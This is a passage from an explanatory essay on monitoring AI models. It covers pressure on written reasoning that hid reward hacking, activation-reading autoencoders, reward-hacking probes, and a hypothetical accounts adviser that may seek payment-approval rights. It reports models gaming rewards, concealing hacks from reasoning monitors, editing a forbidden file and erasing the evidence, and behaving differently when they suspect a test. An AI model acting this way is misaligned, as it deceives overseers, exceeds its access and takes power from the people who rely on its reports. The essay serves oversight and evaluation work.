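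Training can make a model's written reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Hacking here means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

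If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused it to mention them less.

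thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. By that account, Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This may not protect the manager much, because recommending a takeover instead of a new form isn't a hard task.

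Written reasoning is also becoming less informative because newer models can do more without it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A manager who upgrades the adviser may therefore get better advice but find it harder to tell how the adviser reached it.

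### Reading its internal activity

Lindsey cites this trend as one reason Anthropic's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The monitors might show a motive that the model never writes down.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation means.

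To test the method, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors who couldn't see the training data found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new method, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for looking inside the model. This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, and they were looking for a motive that somebody had planted. If they had inspected the accounts adviser and found nothing, the manager would have had little reason to feel reassured.

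The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes mention details that don't appear in the conversation. A reader can check for those, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Detecting a behaviour may be easier than explaining it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect the hacking as it happens. A similar probe for advice slanted towards the adviser's own role would be useful, but building one would first require reliable examples of such advice.

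Even an accurate reading of a model's internal activity may not settle its motive. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Its internal activity translated as a "cleanup to avoid detection." Anthropic was still fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. In the invoice case, internal activity might show that the adviser was hiding that it wanted approval rights, but the manager would still have to find out why it wanted them.

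Reading activations can also help the manager judge the other checks. Using its method, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions. In real use, the figure was below 1%. A pilot with real invoices looks like ordinary work, so how the adviser behaves there probably predicts its later behaviour better than its answers in a swap with an imaginary rival.

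Most operators can't run these inspections because they require access to the model's internal numbers. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained versions for several open models, so a company that runs an open model could try the method on its own adviser. It would need someone who can interpret the results.

### Decisions that depend on the cause

The manager can choose between the form and the takeover without knowing why the adviser recommended the takeover. After the successful pilot, the takeover has a 70% chance of being better. If it would save £1,000 a month more than the form when better and £1,000 a month less when worse, the expected gain is £400 a month, whatever the adviser's motive.

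The same calculation can also favour waiting, again regardless of the adviser's motive. If there were a 30% chance of having to replace the clerks at the earlier figure of £20,000, the expected cost of £6,000 would cancel 15 months of the expected gain, so the manager should keep them and extend the pilot.

The cause matters when the company has to rely on the adviser without checking it. A pilot predicts later performance only if the adviser behaves the same way after the pilot ends. An adviser with an honest misconception or a trained habit probably will, at least on similar invoices. One that behaved well only to pass might not, and approval rights over payments would give it an opportunity to behave differently.

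The manager also needs to know the cause to correct the adviser. If the adviser overestimates how well it reads foreign invoices, the company can give it the measured error rate. If the system prompt contains an instruction to promote a product, the company can delete it. Switching to another maker's model may stop the adviser favouring one brand, but it won't help if both makers' models learned from the same enthusiastic writing about AI. None of these remedies would be enough for a self-interested adviser, which could look for another way to enlarge its role.

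In the example, the probability that self-interest caused the recommendation is still 30%, so the company can reasonably let the adviser read the invoices, but people should keep the right to approve payments.
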